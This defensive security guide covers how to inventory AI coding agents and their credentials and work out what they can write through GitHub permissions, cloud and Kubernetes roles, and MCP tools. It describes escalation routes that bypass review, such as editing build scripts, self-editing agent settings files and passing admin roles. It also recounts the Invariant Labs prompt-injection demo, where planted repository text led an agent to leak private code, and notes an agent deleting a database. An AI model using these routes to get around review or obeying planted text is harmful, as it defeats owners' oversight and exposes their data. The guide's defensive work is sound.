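An agent can often change what a project's automation does without having Workflows (write). According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository contents*, a classic token needs an extra `workflow` scope to modify anything in `.github/workflows`, and fine-grained tokens have a matching permission. But most workflow files are short and call other files. If Tidetable's release workflow runs a build script, an agent with only Contents (write) can change that script. After the merge, the release job runs the new version with the same secrets as before.

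With the Actions (write) permission, an agent can change production without editing any code. When someone re-runs an old workflow run, GitHub uses the code version from the original run. An agent that re-runs last week's release job could therefore redeploy last week's website, including the summer tide bug that Ana has since fixed.

Secrets (write) lets an agent list, create, update and delete GitHub secrets, but not see their values. An agent with this permission can replace Ana's cloud key with one for a different account, and the next release would go to that account. To get the existing key, the agent would need to run a job that uses it.

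The Environments permission covers only the secrets and variables inside an environment. The reviewers and branch limits that protect the environment are covered by the Administration permission.

Someone who can edit a workflow file can request more permissions for the workflow's job token. GitHub warns that a ready-made component in a job can use the token even if the workflow never explicitly passes it on. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

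### Why `id-token: write` matters

A job needs `id-token: write` to get from GitHub the signed identity token that a cloud provider can exchange for access. GitHub states that this setting gives no write access to other resources. The only accepted values are `write` and `none`, according to GitHub's documentation for Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside workflows.

The effect of this line depends on what the cloud role is allowed to do and which jobs meet the role's conditions. A reviewer who finds the line by searching for "write" and looks it up might reasonably dismiss it without checking either.

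GitHub's examples of such conditions vary widely. One admits only jobs that use a particular shared workflow file from the `main` branch. Another admits every job in a repository, whatever its branch, and a third admits jobs from every repository with the same owner. If Ana chose the second condition for Tidetable's repository, an agent with Contents (write) and Workflows (write) could put a new workflow on a side branch, include the `id-token: write` line, and use the cloud role from there. The agent could then change the website without merging anything, even with the review rule on `main` still in force.

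A condition that names an environment can fail in a similar way. Creating an environment through GitHub's API requires the Administration (write) permission. But SpecterOps, a security company that publishes a model of GitHub permissions, notes that an account can also create one by editing a workflow to name an environment that doesn't exist yet. The new environment has no required reviewers. If Ana's cloud role trusts the environment name "production" and she never set up that environment, a job on a side branch can create it and meet the condition.

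### Cloud and cluster permissions

AWS sorts every action into one of five access levels: List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management (Parkinson et al.). Kubernetes, which runs software across a cluster of machines, instead defines each permission by combining a verb such as "create" with a type of resource. Three of its verbs, `escalate`, `bind` and `impersonate`, can give the holder authority beyond their other permissions.

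| Permission | What it changes directly | What it can change indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| AWS List | Nothing; shows which resources exist | Little by itself |
| AWS Read | Nothing; shows contents and settings | Anything a credential in those contents opens |
| AWS Tagging | Labels on resources | Policy, if access rules refer to the labels |
| AWS Write | Deployment state: creates, changes or deletes resources | Whatever the changed resources can reach |
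| AWS Permissions management | Policy: who may do what | Any resource the edited policy covers |
| AWS right to pass a role | Nothing until another action uses it | Everything the passed role permits |
| Kubernetes `escalate` | Nothing until the holder edits a role | Permissions the holder lacked |
| Kubernetes `bind` | Nothing until the holder assigns a role | Everything that role permits |
| Kubernetes `impersonate` | Nothing; sends requests under another identity | Everything that identity may change |

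AWS classes the right to pass a role as Write, so a reviewer who searches only for Permissions management will miss it. Many AWS services act under a role chosen by whoever sets up the service. Before accepting the choice, AWS checks that the person may pass that role to the service. Suppose Ana's agent cannot edit access policies but can create small cloud programs and pass any role in her account. It can write a program, attach an administrator role and run the program with administrator rights.

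In Kubernetes, a role is a list of permissions, and a binding gives that role to an account. By default, users who can edit roles or create bindings can't grant permissions they don't have themselves. The `escalate` permission removes this limit for editing roles, and `bind` removes it for creating bindings. `impersonate` lets its holder send requests as another user, group or service account (an account for software), with that identity's permissions.

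An agent may not need any of these verbs. If it can start programs in a Kubernetes namespace, which is a division of the cluster, it can run them under any service account in that namespace, including a powerful one. Kubernetes has no equivalent of AWS's check on passing a role.

The word "list" also means different things on the two platforms. An AWS action at the List level shows that a secret exists, but in Kubernetes, permission to list secrets lets the holder read their contents.

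### Why policy writes rank highest

If Ana's agent can edit the review rule, it can remove the review requirement, merge its change and then restore the requirement. Permission to change a policy is therefore at least as powerful as the permissions the policy controls, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder also asked who may change an access list.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to turn this into numbers. In their system, an agent draws on a budget to get extra authority, with reading weighted 1, writing 3 and administering 9. They say the resulting figure is a signal for comparing actions, not an estimate of how much damage an action would do. The ranking is a convincing order in which to investigate permissions, but the exact weights are a choice.

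The effects of a policy write can also remain after someone reverses it. An administrator's token can add a deploy key with write access, and GitHub warns that anyone who has its private key can keep using it even after leaving the organisation. If Ben noticed that the review rule was gone and restored it, the deploy key would still work.

According to GitHub, a token with an organisation's Administration (write) permission can change which ready-made components workflows may use across all of the organisation's repositories. SpecterOps also treats permission to edit an organisation's custom roles as a route to further access, because an account that can edit its own role can give itself more permissions.

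Some changes to access policy look like routine record-keeping. GitHub lets an organisation attach custom properties to its repositories, such as a label for the team or the type of environment, and include them in the identity tokens that jobs present to a cloud provider. If the provider grants access to every repository labelled "production", anyone who can edit that label can decide which repositories get access. Editing tags on AWS resources can also change who has access.

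The ranking has two limits. An ordinary policy write is less powerful on platforms that, like Kubernetes, let people edit rules but stop them from granting more than they already have. The ranking also measures how far a permission reaches, not how quickly it does harm. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, did so without changing any policy.

### The agent's own files

Coding agents read instructions from files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. Their settings files may list commands they can run without asking, and their tool configuration files list the MCP servers they should connect to. Teams often store these files in the repository so everyone's agent works the same way. An agent with Contents (write) can then edit part of its own policy.

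A changed instruction file affects what the agent tries to do, while a changed settings file can remove the approval step for a command. A new entry in the tool configuration may start another program on a developer's laptop, where it could use any stored credentials. Some agents ask the user before they accept a new tool server or a change to their settings, so a reviewer has to check each product.

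Edits to settings files can take effect before anyone merges them. If Ana's agent changes the settings on a side branch and Ben opens that branch on his laptop to review it, his agent may read the changed files. An agent with a shell tool can also edit the copy on its own machine without GitHub access.

None of these files can add permissions to a credential, so they matter most where the token is broad and the settings are the main restriction. This is common on developers' laptops.

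### When writing to a branch is a deployment

Unlike Tidetable, some projects have no separate release workflow. Argo CD and Flux, two programs for managing Kubernetes clusters, watch a repository and change the cluster to match it. GitHub Pages can publish a website directly from a branch. In these setups, anyone who can write to the branch can deploy, even without a cloud key or permission to run workflows.

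A privilege map should record which branches a permission lets an agent change and what happens to changes on each branch. Contents (write) applies to the whole repository, so only branch protection prevents an agent that can write drafts from also changing a release branch. If a request to create or update a file doesn't name a branch, GitHub uses the repository's default branch, which is usually `main`. If `main` is unprotected and a hosting service publishes it, an agent that omits the optional branch name will change the public website.

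### Labels, issues, caches and feature flags

Some permissions can't be classified until the reviewer knows what reads the thing they change.

Adding a label can start a workflow, and some projects use this to let a maintainer approve tests of a stranger's code. The Triage role can apply labels, although GitHub recommends it for people who manage issues "without write access". If Tidetable had a label that started a deployment, an agent with Triage could deploy. SpecterOps does not count adding a label as a route to further access in its model. That is sensible for most labels, which only sort issues and pull requests, but it means a reviewer has to look for label triggers in the workflow files.

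Issue text changes nothing until someone acts on it. Almost anyone can open an issue on a public repository and edit it later. If Ana reads an issue and tells her agent to fix it, the author may edit the text before the agent reads it, and the agent will work from the new version. This gives the author an indirect route to Tidetable's code, limited by the agent's permissions and any review of its work.

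Caches store downloaded or partly built files so that later jobs run faster. A bad file in a cache that only the test workflow uses can spoil a test. If the release workflow uses the same cache, the file can end up in the published product, so permission to write to the cache is also indirect permission to change what is deployed.

Feature flags are switches that a running program checks to decide how to behave. Suppose Ana and Ben have released a new tide formula but left it switched off, with the flag stored in a separate online service. An agent that can change the flag can give every visitor the new formula without touching the repository or a workflow. Changing the flag is therefore a direct deployment write, even if the agent's tool is named "update setting". It is a policy write if the flag controls who may use a feature or whether the program checks a login.

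## How do you find every agent, tool and credential?

Ana can look up what a permission changes only once she knows that somebody holds it, and no single page lists everything that can write to Tidetable. GitHub's settings show some of the credentials and the cloud provider's settings show others, while an agent may be installed only on a laptop. An inventory therefore has to work from both ends:

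1. List every credential that GitHub, the cloud provider and the package registry accept for Tidetable.
2. List every agent, by searching workflow files, developers' machines and the other software the team uses.
3. Match each agent with the credentials it uses and the ones it could read.
4. Find an owner for each match, and investigate whatever is left over.

Credentials and agents left unmatched are often the most useful findings. A credential that matches no known person, script or agent may belong to an agent nobody has found, and an agent with no known credential is probably using someone's login.

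### Credentials that GitHub and the cloud provider accept

As an owner of the organisation that holds Tidetable, Ana can open its list of installed apps and see each app's permissions and repositories. The cloud security company Wiz studied more than 1,000 corporate environments for its *State of SDLC Security 2026* (2026). It found that GitHub apps frequently request access to repository contents, pull requests and workflow settings, and that many popular ones request write access by default, which is a reason to start with this list. The list doesn't show how an app decides what to do, so a code review app looks the same after its maker adds a language model. It also leaves out services that Ben has authorised to act as him, which he has to look up in his own account.

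Personal access tokens are harder to list. If an organisation requires approval for fine-grained tokens, an owner must approve each one before it can access anything private. Owners can also view and revoke these tokens. Neither control covers classic tokens, like the one in Ana's tool server. According to GitHub, the owners' page doesn't list classic tokens, and they can access the organisation's resources until they expire, unless the organisation has restricted them.

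Ana can ask Ben which classic tokens he has, or she can block them all and see what stops working. Blocking gives a more complete answer, but a job that runs once a quarter might not fail for months. Blocking also doesn't affect SSH keys that someone created with a token, according to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*.

GitHub lists deploy keys in each repository's settings, so an organisation with hundreds of repositories needs a script to collect them. The list shows whether a key has write access, but not where the private key is or how many copies exist. GitHub hides the values of stored secrets, so if one has a name like `DEPLOY_2`, Ana has to ask whoever added it which service it gives access to.

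At the cloud provider, she lists the service accounts, their long-lived keys and the roles that outside systems can take on. She also copies each role's conditions into the inventory. The provider's logs show which role was used for a request, but not whether a release script or an agent in the same job sent it.

### Agents in workflow files

Suppose Ben once added a workflow in which an agent suggests labels for new issues, and Ana has forgotten about it. The file could have any name, so she has to search the contents. Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026), in *GHAgentCI*, searched the workflow histories of about 196,000 active GitHub repositories for four kinds of evidence:

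- a ready-made component for running an agent, such as `anthropics/claude-code-action`;
- a shell step that runs an agent's command-line program, such as `claude -p` or `codex exec`;
- a file named `copilot-setup-steps.yml`, which prepares a machine for GitHub's Copilot agent but doesn't start it;
- a `.lock.yml` file that GitHub Agentic Workflows has generated from a written task description.

Searching only for ready-made components is becoming less effective. These components accounted for 73.9% of newly detected agent workflows in the second quarter of 2025 but 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026, as more projects used shell commands and GitHub Agentic Workflows.

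A variable named `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` is weaker evidence of an agent, because an ordinary program can call a language model without letting it choose actions. Ogenrwot and colleagues checked 96 cases with only this kind of evidence by hand and confirmed an agent in 41. They left such cases out of their adoption counts, which makes sense for a study, but someone compiling an inventory should open the files, because missing an agent is worse than reading a harmless workflow.

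The search also misses some agents. The researchers checked 200 workflows that contained words such as "agent" but that their program had not flagged, and 11 of them ran an agent. The program reads only the default branch, and it can miss an agent inside a wrapper or in a shared workflow from another repository. Ana should search side branches too, because a job on one of them may be able to use her cloud role.

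### Agents on developers' machines

According to Wiz, at least 80% of the organisations it studied have developers who use AI extensions in their code editors. Developers often adopt these tools on their own, and an organisation often has several. Security teams often have limited knowledge of which tools are installed or what they can access. Wiz's customers tend to be large companies that rely heavily on the cloud, so the percentage may not hold for smaller ones.

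On each machine, the reviewer looks for coding agents and editor extensions, then for the settings files that list their tool servers. These files may be in the project folder, the user's home folder or both. Each entry usually gives the server's address or the program that starts it, and often the credential or the name of the variable that contains it. The reviewer can then request the server's tool list, but must still work out which of those tools can write.

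Next, the reviewer looks for credentials that the agent could read even though no one assigned them to it. The reviewer starts in the agent's working directory, checking for `.env` files, scripts, notebooks and configuration files that contain keys. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff by 1Password, a password manager company. About a quarter of the developers surveyed said they put credentials directly into scripts or configuration files.

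The search must extend beyond the working directory, because an unconfined shell tool can open any file its user can open. On Ana's laptop, the search would include her SSH keys, her saved cloud and registry logins, and the environment variables her shell passes to every program. She should write down where each secret is and what it gives access to, but never the secret itself, or anyone who obtains the inventory will have every key in it.

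Some credentials will be outside the company's machines and repositories. When Wiz looked for leaked secrets at 50 prominent AI companies, 56% of the secrets that affected a company were in employees' personal repositories.

### Agents under a person's name or inside other software

An agent that uses a developer's login is hard to find in GitHub's records. Some coding agents add a line to each commit (a saved set of changes) that names the agent as co-author. Searching for these lines can reveal some agents, but developers can turn them off, so a commit without one may still be an agent's work.

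BlueFlag Security, which sells software for monitoring development accounts, tries to get around this by combining two kinds of evidence. Its product looks for agents in code changes and builds. It also uses data from security software already on developers' machines to find AI tools whose work never reaches a repository (Help Net Security, *BlueFlag Security adds controls for AI agents working under developer identities*, 2026). People on a small team like Tidetable's can get most of this information by asking each other, as long as nobody expects to get in trouble for admitting to an unapproved tool.

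Agents built into business software are easy to overlook because they don't look like development tools. Ben might have connected the assistant in the project's chat service to GitHub so it could open issues. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, explains that users see a helpful assistant but not its credentials, which are in the tool settings. Business staff often create these agents without the normal access review. Token Security found that 65.4% of such chatbots had never been used but still had working credentials.

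Ana has to look through the administration pages of the chat, ticketing and document services for agents, connectors and automations. The same connection may appear on GitHub as an installed app, as a token or only under Ben's name.

### What one record contains

Each record covers one agent and one credential. The table shows the record for Ana's coding agent and the token in its tool server's settings.

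| Field | Entry | How Ana finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Ana | She installed the agent |
| Purpose | Fix reported bugs and open pull requests | Her own description |
| Triggering events | Ana's requests; nothing automatic | The agent's settings |
| Who can write its input | Ana, Ben, anyone who can open an issue, and the authors of web pages it reads | The repository's settings and the agent's tools |
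| Tools | About 40 from GitHub's MCP server | The server's tool list |
| Credential | Classic personal access token, stored in the tool server's settings file | The settings file |
| Scope | `repo`, covering every repository Ana can access | Her token page on GitHub |
| Expiry | None | Her token page |
| Last use | December 3, 2026 | Her token page, which doesn't separate the agent's use from hers |

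The agent can also read Ana's SSH key through its shell tool, so the key needs its own record, with a note that nobody assigned it to the agent.

The inventory needs separate fields for the events that trigger an agent and the people who can write its input. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% of agent workflows that start from an issue or comment restrict who can trigger them, while only 19% declare what the job token may do. Restricting who can trigger an agent doesn't restrict who writes the text it reads. If only Ben can start the labelling agent, he may still start it on an issue that a stranger wrote.

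The last-use date helps to find abandoned agents. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that Arrakis Security, another vendor, examined thousands of its customers' agents and found that about 76% of the enabled ones had not run for 60 days. An unsigned web request from outside the organisation would still start about a quarter of the inactive agents. However, some agents run only once every three months, so 60 days without a run doesn't prove that nobody needs them. According to *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of agent runs on GitHub, the platform's retention limits eventually make run records unavailable, so Ana should copy the dates before that happens.

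### BlueFlag's figures for 2026

BlueFlag's *The State of Developer Risk 2026* gives an idea of what such an inventory might turn up. These are the main figures in Help Net Security's *99% of repository access tokens never expire*:

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Non-human identities with repository access, per human developer | 8 |
| Measured repository tokens with no expiry date | 99% |
| Measured repository tokens that can change code | 84% |
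| Measured repository tokens unused for more than 90 days and not revoked | 47% |
| Developer and service accounts used by agents that have administrator permissions | 68% |
| Organisations with unapproved agents | 83% |

BlueFlag sells a remedy for these problems, and Help Net Security's summary doesn't include how many organisations the figures cover or how BlueFlag chose them. The figures are therefore more useful for deciding what to check than for estimating what an average company would find.

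Some of these figures also depend on how BlueFlag counted. The ratio of eight to one treats each access token as an identity, so a bot account with two tokens could count three times. The 68% describes the accounts that agents work under, not the agents, and the summary doesn't specify whether an administrator of one small repository counts the same as an administrator of the whole organisation. Most of the organisations had no list of approved tools, so some of the "unapproved" agents may be ones that nobody had been asked to approve rather than ones that staff had hidden.

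Other research suggests that staff do bypass approval. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports that 76% of employees in a study by Delinea, an identity security company, said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. The SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, surveyed more than 500 security professionals and found that 74% of organisations already use agents or automations that need credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. This result supports the view that agents with credentials are common, but it doesn't test BlueFlag's ratio or its figures on tokens.

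### Are GitHub workflows still over-privileged?

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the often repeated figure that 99.8% of workflows have excessive permissions, which Parkinson and colleagues also cite. The researchers examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories, found through GitHub activity between 2019 and July 2021. The figure mostly measures GitHub's default at the time, which let a workflow write to its repository unless somebody changed the setting. Only about 900 workflows set their own permissions. The researchers counted write access as excessive without testing whether each workflow needed it.

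Maintainers also had little time to change it, because GitHub (2021) introduced the permissions setting only in April of that year. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for new organisations and for new repositories in personal accounts. Existing organisations and repositories kept their settings. New repositories inherit their organisation's default, so one created today in an old organisation can still start with write access. Four months after the change, GitHub (2023) reported that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't need.

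More recent studies measure different things, so they don't show how far the 99.8% has fallen. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) found no permissions setting in 71.2% of 382 sampled workflows. The paper describes the default as full write access, but since GitHub's 2023 change, a workflow without the setting may have read-only access. Ana has to check the default in Tidetable's settings.

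The current version of *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025), which uses workflows from October 2026, classed 46.3% of 12,915 jobs as over-privileged, meaning that at least one step would receive a permission that only another step needs. This can happen even when the maintainers have declared exactly what the job requires, because GitHub issues one token for the whole job. If an agent runs as one step in a job, its inventory record should therefore list the whole job's permissions.

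### Keeping the inventory current

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as somebody adds a tool or edits a workflow. Certain events should prompt Ana to check the affected records again:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| Someone installs an app, creates a token or adds a tool server | The new credential, its scope and its owner |
| An agent or tool server gets an update | The tool list, which can change while the settings stay the same |
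| A workflow, an agent's settings or a cloud role's conditions change | Triggers, scope, and the jobs that can use the role |
| Someone joins, leaves or changes jobs | Every record they own, and agents that use their login |
| A private repository becomes public | Who can now write the agent's input |
| The team stops using an agent | Whether its credentials still work |
| A credential leaks or an agent misbehaves | Every place that holds a copy of the credential, and everything it opens |

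GitHub can notify Ana about some of these events, but not when Ben adds a tool server on his laptop, so she also needs to repeat the full search regularly, perhaps every three months for a project of Tidetable's size and more often where many people install agents.

The search terms also need updating. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (May 2026) counted 1,027 entries in the AI category of GitHub's marketplace for ready-made components. By September 8, Ogenrwot and colleagues found 1,122 repositories listed there.

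Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 10% of the repositories that adopted agent workflows had none left after a month, and 44% had none after a year, though some may only have moved the agent to a shared workflow elsewhere. Deleting a workflow file stops the agent from running there, but a stored key keeps working until someone revokes it at the service that issued it. Ana should then check that the service rejects the old key, because people can miss one, as the makers of the coding agent Cline did with a token.

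## How can you tell whether a tool can write?

Ana's inventory lists about 40 tools for her coding agent, and she still has to work out which can change something. She has three kinds of evidence about each one. The description is the server author's account of the tool. The code determines what happens when the agent calls it. The credential determines which of the resulting requests GitHub or another service will accept.

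These can disagree, as they do for the four imaginary tools below.

| Description | What the code does | Credential | Can the agent write with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists issues | Reads issues | Classic token with `repo` scope | No, although the token would allow it |
| Creates a branch | Creates a branch | Token that can only read | No, because GitHub refuses the request |
| Fetches the latest tide report | Fetches the report and saves a copy in the repository | Token with Contents (write) | Yes, although the description mentions only reading |
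| Runs the tests | Runs any command it receives | Every credential on Ana's laptop | Yes, wherever those credentials allow it |

A reviewer who read only the descriptions would misjudge the last three tools. One who checked only the credentials would misjudge the first.

### The intersection rule

What an agent can do directly with a tool is the overlap of three sets:

direct authority = operations the tool implements ∩ operations the credential covers ∩ operations the resource permits

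The symbol ∩ means an operation counts only if it is in all three sets. Each entry pairs an operation with a resource, so writing to Tidetable and writing to another of Ana's repositories are separate entries.

Suppose a tool server can push commits to any branch and merge pull requests in any repository. Ana gives it a fine-grained token with Contents (write) for the Tidetable repository alone. Tidetable's branch protection blocks direct pushes to `main` and requires an approving review before a merge. The agent can therefore change Tidetable's other branches freely, but can merge into `main` only after somebody has approved the pull request.

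The rule also works when some evidence is missing. If Ana can't read a server's code, she can assume it implements every possible operation. The tool can then do at most what both the credential and the resource's own rules allow. The credential is usually the best place to start, because GitHub enforces its scope regardless of how the server is written.

The result applies to an agent that calls the tool in the normal way. The server holds the token and, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, can use the token's full scope. If the server's author turns malicious or somebody breaks into the server, they can do anything the token allows, even though the server's only tool lists issues. If a server holds several credentials, Ana has to work out the overlap for each and combine the results. The rule also leaves out indirect effects, such as a release job that starts after a push.

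### Shells, database queries and web requests

A tool's code is a useful limit only if the tool does a fixed job. A shell tool runs whatever command the model writes, so it can do anything that any program on the machine can do. The agent is then limited only by what its reachable credentials cover and what the resources permit. Ana's agent, for example, could push a commit with her SSH key.

A general web-request tool has nearly the same effect. GitHub, cloud providers and package registries all accept changes through web requests, so a tool that can send any request to any address can perform any of their operations. It usually also needs a credential, which the agent might find in a file or a proxy might attach.

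Some tools are harder to classify. One example in the Model Context Protocol specification is `execute_sql`, which runs whatever database query the model supplies. The agent can use it to read records or delete them, depending on the query, so Ana would have to check what the tool's database account is allowed to do.

A coding mistake can also turn a narrow tool into something close to a shell. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines a server called blog-publisher, which manages blog posts by running git commands on the user's machine. Its code inserted text from the caller into those commands without checking it, so a caller could make the server run other commands too. The server also changed repositories directly on the machine, where GitHub's access controls don't apply.

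Many coding agents have a built-in shell, so a review that covers only MCP servers will miss it. In a March post about tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that unrestricted shell access is equally dangerous whether it comes from an MCP server or is built into the agent.

### MCP's read-only and destructive hints

Annotations are short notes that a server's author can attach to a tool for client software to read. Four of them describe the tool's behaviour:

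| Annotation | What it indicates | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may delete or overwrite something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or content | True |

The defaults are set to the worst case, so a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that can write and destroy. But according to the March post, many servers have no annotations and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

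A tool with `destructiveHint` set to false may still be able to write, because the setting means only that the tool's changes add things. It would be accurate for a tool that creates a branch, publishes a new package version or starts a deployment. A reviewer who searches for destructive tools would miss all three, and should instead look for every tool that isn't marked read-only.

MCP does not check annotations against the code, so a server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. When contributors first discussed annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The contributors compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol's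 *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, is stricter and advises clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

Ana can still use the hints, but she needs to confirm any read-only mark from the code or the credential. If a tool is marked as able to write, or has no mark, she can record it as a write tool without further checks, since an author has little reason to exaggerate what a tool can do.

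A wrong hint can do more harm in a client that skips the approval prompt for read-only tools, because the user never sees the call. Clients are supposed to skip the prompt only for servers they trust, but the March post reports that most clients treat any installed server as trusted.

### What the 2026 authorization rules add

Scopes offer firmer protection than hints because a server can refuse a request that exceeds them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, sets out how a client gets a token for a server it reaches over the web:

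1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and should list the scopes the client needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client requests a token with those scopes from an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. It must specify which MCP server the token is for, and the user approves the request.
3. The MCP server checks that the token is meant for it and has the right scopes, then handles the request.
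4. If a later call needs more, such as `files:write`, the server should refuse with an "insufficient scope" error that lists the scopes required. The client can then request a new token.

An agent can start with read access and request write access only when a task requires it. MCP servers must reject tokens issued for other servers, but anyone who obtains a token can still use it at the server it was issued for.

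However, the scopes tend to accumulate, because in the last step the client requests the new scopes together with all those it requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time and need more privileges as new information comes in. But an agent that got write access for one task in the morning may still have it for an unrelated task in the afternoon. Ana should record both the scopes the agent starts with and the widest set she might approve.

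The initial set of scopes can be broad too. If the server doesn't list the scopes needed for a request, the client requests every scope on the server's general list of supported ones. According to the specification, this list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but a server's author may put every scope on it.

The rules cover the connection between the client and the MCP server. The server needs a separate credential to contact GitHub, because the rules forbid MCP servers from accepting or passing on tokens meant for other services. An agent might therefore have a read-only token for the MCP server while the server has full write access to GitHub. In that case, the server must enforce its own scopes correctly to keep the agent from writing to GitHub.

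Authorization is also optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange messages directly with the client are supposed to take their credentials from the environment instead, as Ana's server takes her token from its settings. The new rules don't narrow that token's permissions. Many servers on the public internet also lack authorization. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an earlier scan of 7,973 public servers by Zhou and colleagues, which found that most lacked credentials for OAuth, the framework behind the MCP rules.

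### GitHub's MCP server with two different tokens

Parkinson and colleagues counted about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in version 1.11.0 of GitHub's MCP server, released on August 25, 2026, using a classic token with the `repo` scope. Other published counts differ because the tools change between versions and users can turn groups of tools on or off, so Ana should record the version, the groups in use and the type of token next to any count.

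Suppose she replaces the classic token with a fine-grained one that can only read Tidetable. The code for the 16 write tools hasn't changed, and the tools may still be on the agent's list, because a server doesn't have to match the list to the caller's scopes. If the agent calls one of them, GitHub refuses the request.

She could also keep the classic token and turn on the server's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled, according to the March post. This removes the write tools but leaves the token unchanged.

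| Setup | Write tools that work | Writes the token allows |
|---|---|---|
| Classic token with `repo` scope | 16 | Every repository Ana can write to |
| The same token, with the server in read-only mode | None | Every repository Ana can write to |
| Fine-grained token that can only read Tidetable | None | None |

Read-only mode is enough only if the agent can't get at the token another way. Ana's agent can, through its shell, so she needs the fine-grained token. She also has to deal with the SSH key.

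To test the result, Ana can have the agent try to create a branch with a harmless name in Tidetable. If the branch appears, the agent can write. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because a mistake in the request or a temporary fault would also make the attempt fail. She can rule these out by repeating the request with a token that allows writing. When she asks the server for its tool list, she should use the agent's credential, because a server may return a different list for hers.

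### The Invariant Labs demonstration

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack mentioned earlier, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to publish private ones. According to Parkinson and colleagues, who cite the company's report by Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, it depended on this chain of permissions:

1. A stranger could put text in a public repository.
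2. The user's agent read that text through GitHub's MCP server.
3. The agent's token also gave it access to the user's private repositories.
4. The agent could publish what it found there.

The planted text instructed the agent to carry out the last two steps. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes the case as the work of real attackers, but it was a demonstration by researchers.

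This could work even if every tool did exactly what its description said. GitHub accepted the requests because the token covered them. A reviewer who compared every description with the code would have found nothing wrong. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". The March post makes the same point about annotations, since a note on a single tool can't show what the agent's other tools make possible.

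Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a fine-grained token with read access to only the repository in question would have prevented the attack. With that token, the agent could neither have read the private repositories nor published anything on GitHub. A token that could read every repository but write to none would have blocked only the publishing, and an agent with a web-request tool might still have sent the private code somewhere else.

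### How reliable are automated scanners?

Ana can read the code of one or two servers herself. A company with hundreds of them would probably use a scanner. Some scanners search the code without running it (static analysis), some run the server in an isolated environment and record what it does (dynamic analysis), and some do both.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a scanner that combines static and dynamic analysis. The static part looks for patterns such as a Python instruction that opens a file for writing. The dynamic part sends test inputs to each tool and records the files it opens, the programs it starts and the network connections it makes. The researchers tested the scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static part flagged both Python servers but none of the seven written in JavaScript,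 which it doesn't yet support. The dynamic part flagged all nine.

The perfect score for dynamic analysis is hard to interpret because the researchers tested no harmless servers, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Five of the JavaScript servers also received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a deceptive name. The scanner may have been flagging something most JavaScript servers do.

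Huang and colleagues also ran the scanner on 491 samples from a collection of poisoned tool descriptions, which contain text meant to mislead an agent. It flagged 367 (74.7%). The paper also reports a 100% detection rate, but only for samples with the explicit signs that the scanner looks for.

Li and colleagues used static analysis on a much larger sample, 2,562 servers listed on the website MCP Market. They found network operations in 1,438 servers (56%), system operations such as starting another program in 1,237 (48%), and file operations in 613 (24%). These counts don't measure how many servers can write, because file operations include reading and a network request may fetch a web page or delete a database. The paper gives no error rate for the classification. The figure for system operations is still a useful warning, because a reviewer who finds such code has to check whether an agent's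 input can reach it.

Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers tend to contain riskier operations, because projects with 0 to 10 stars on GitHub (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) accounted for 1,837 "API calls". But the totals for all the popularity groups add up to 2,562, exactly the number of servers in the study. They must therefore be counts of servers, and the large figure means only that most servers have few stars. When the same data are converted to shares, the pattern is reversed:

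| GitHub stars | Servers | With system operations | With file operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 68% | 52% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 91% | 62% |
| More than 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 90% |

Popular projects may contain more code, and so more operations of every kind. Either way, a high star count doesn't mean that a server can't write.

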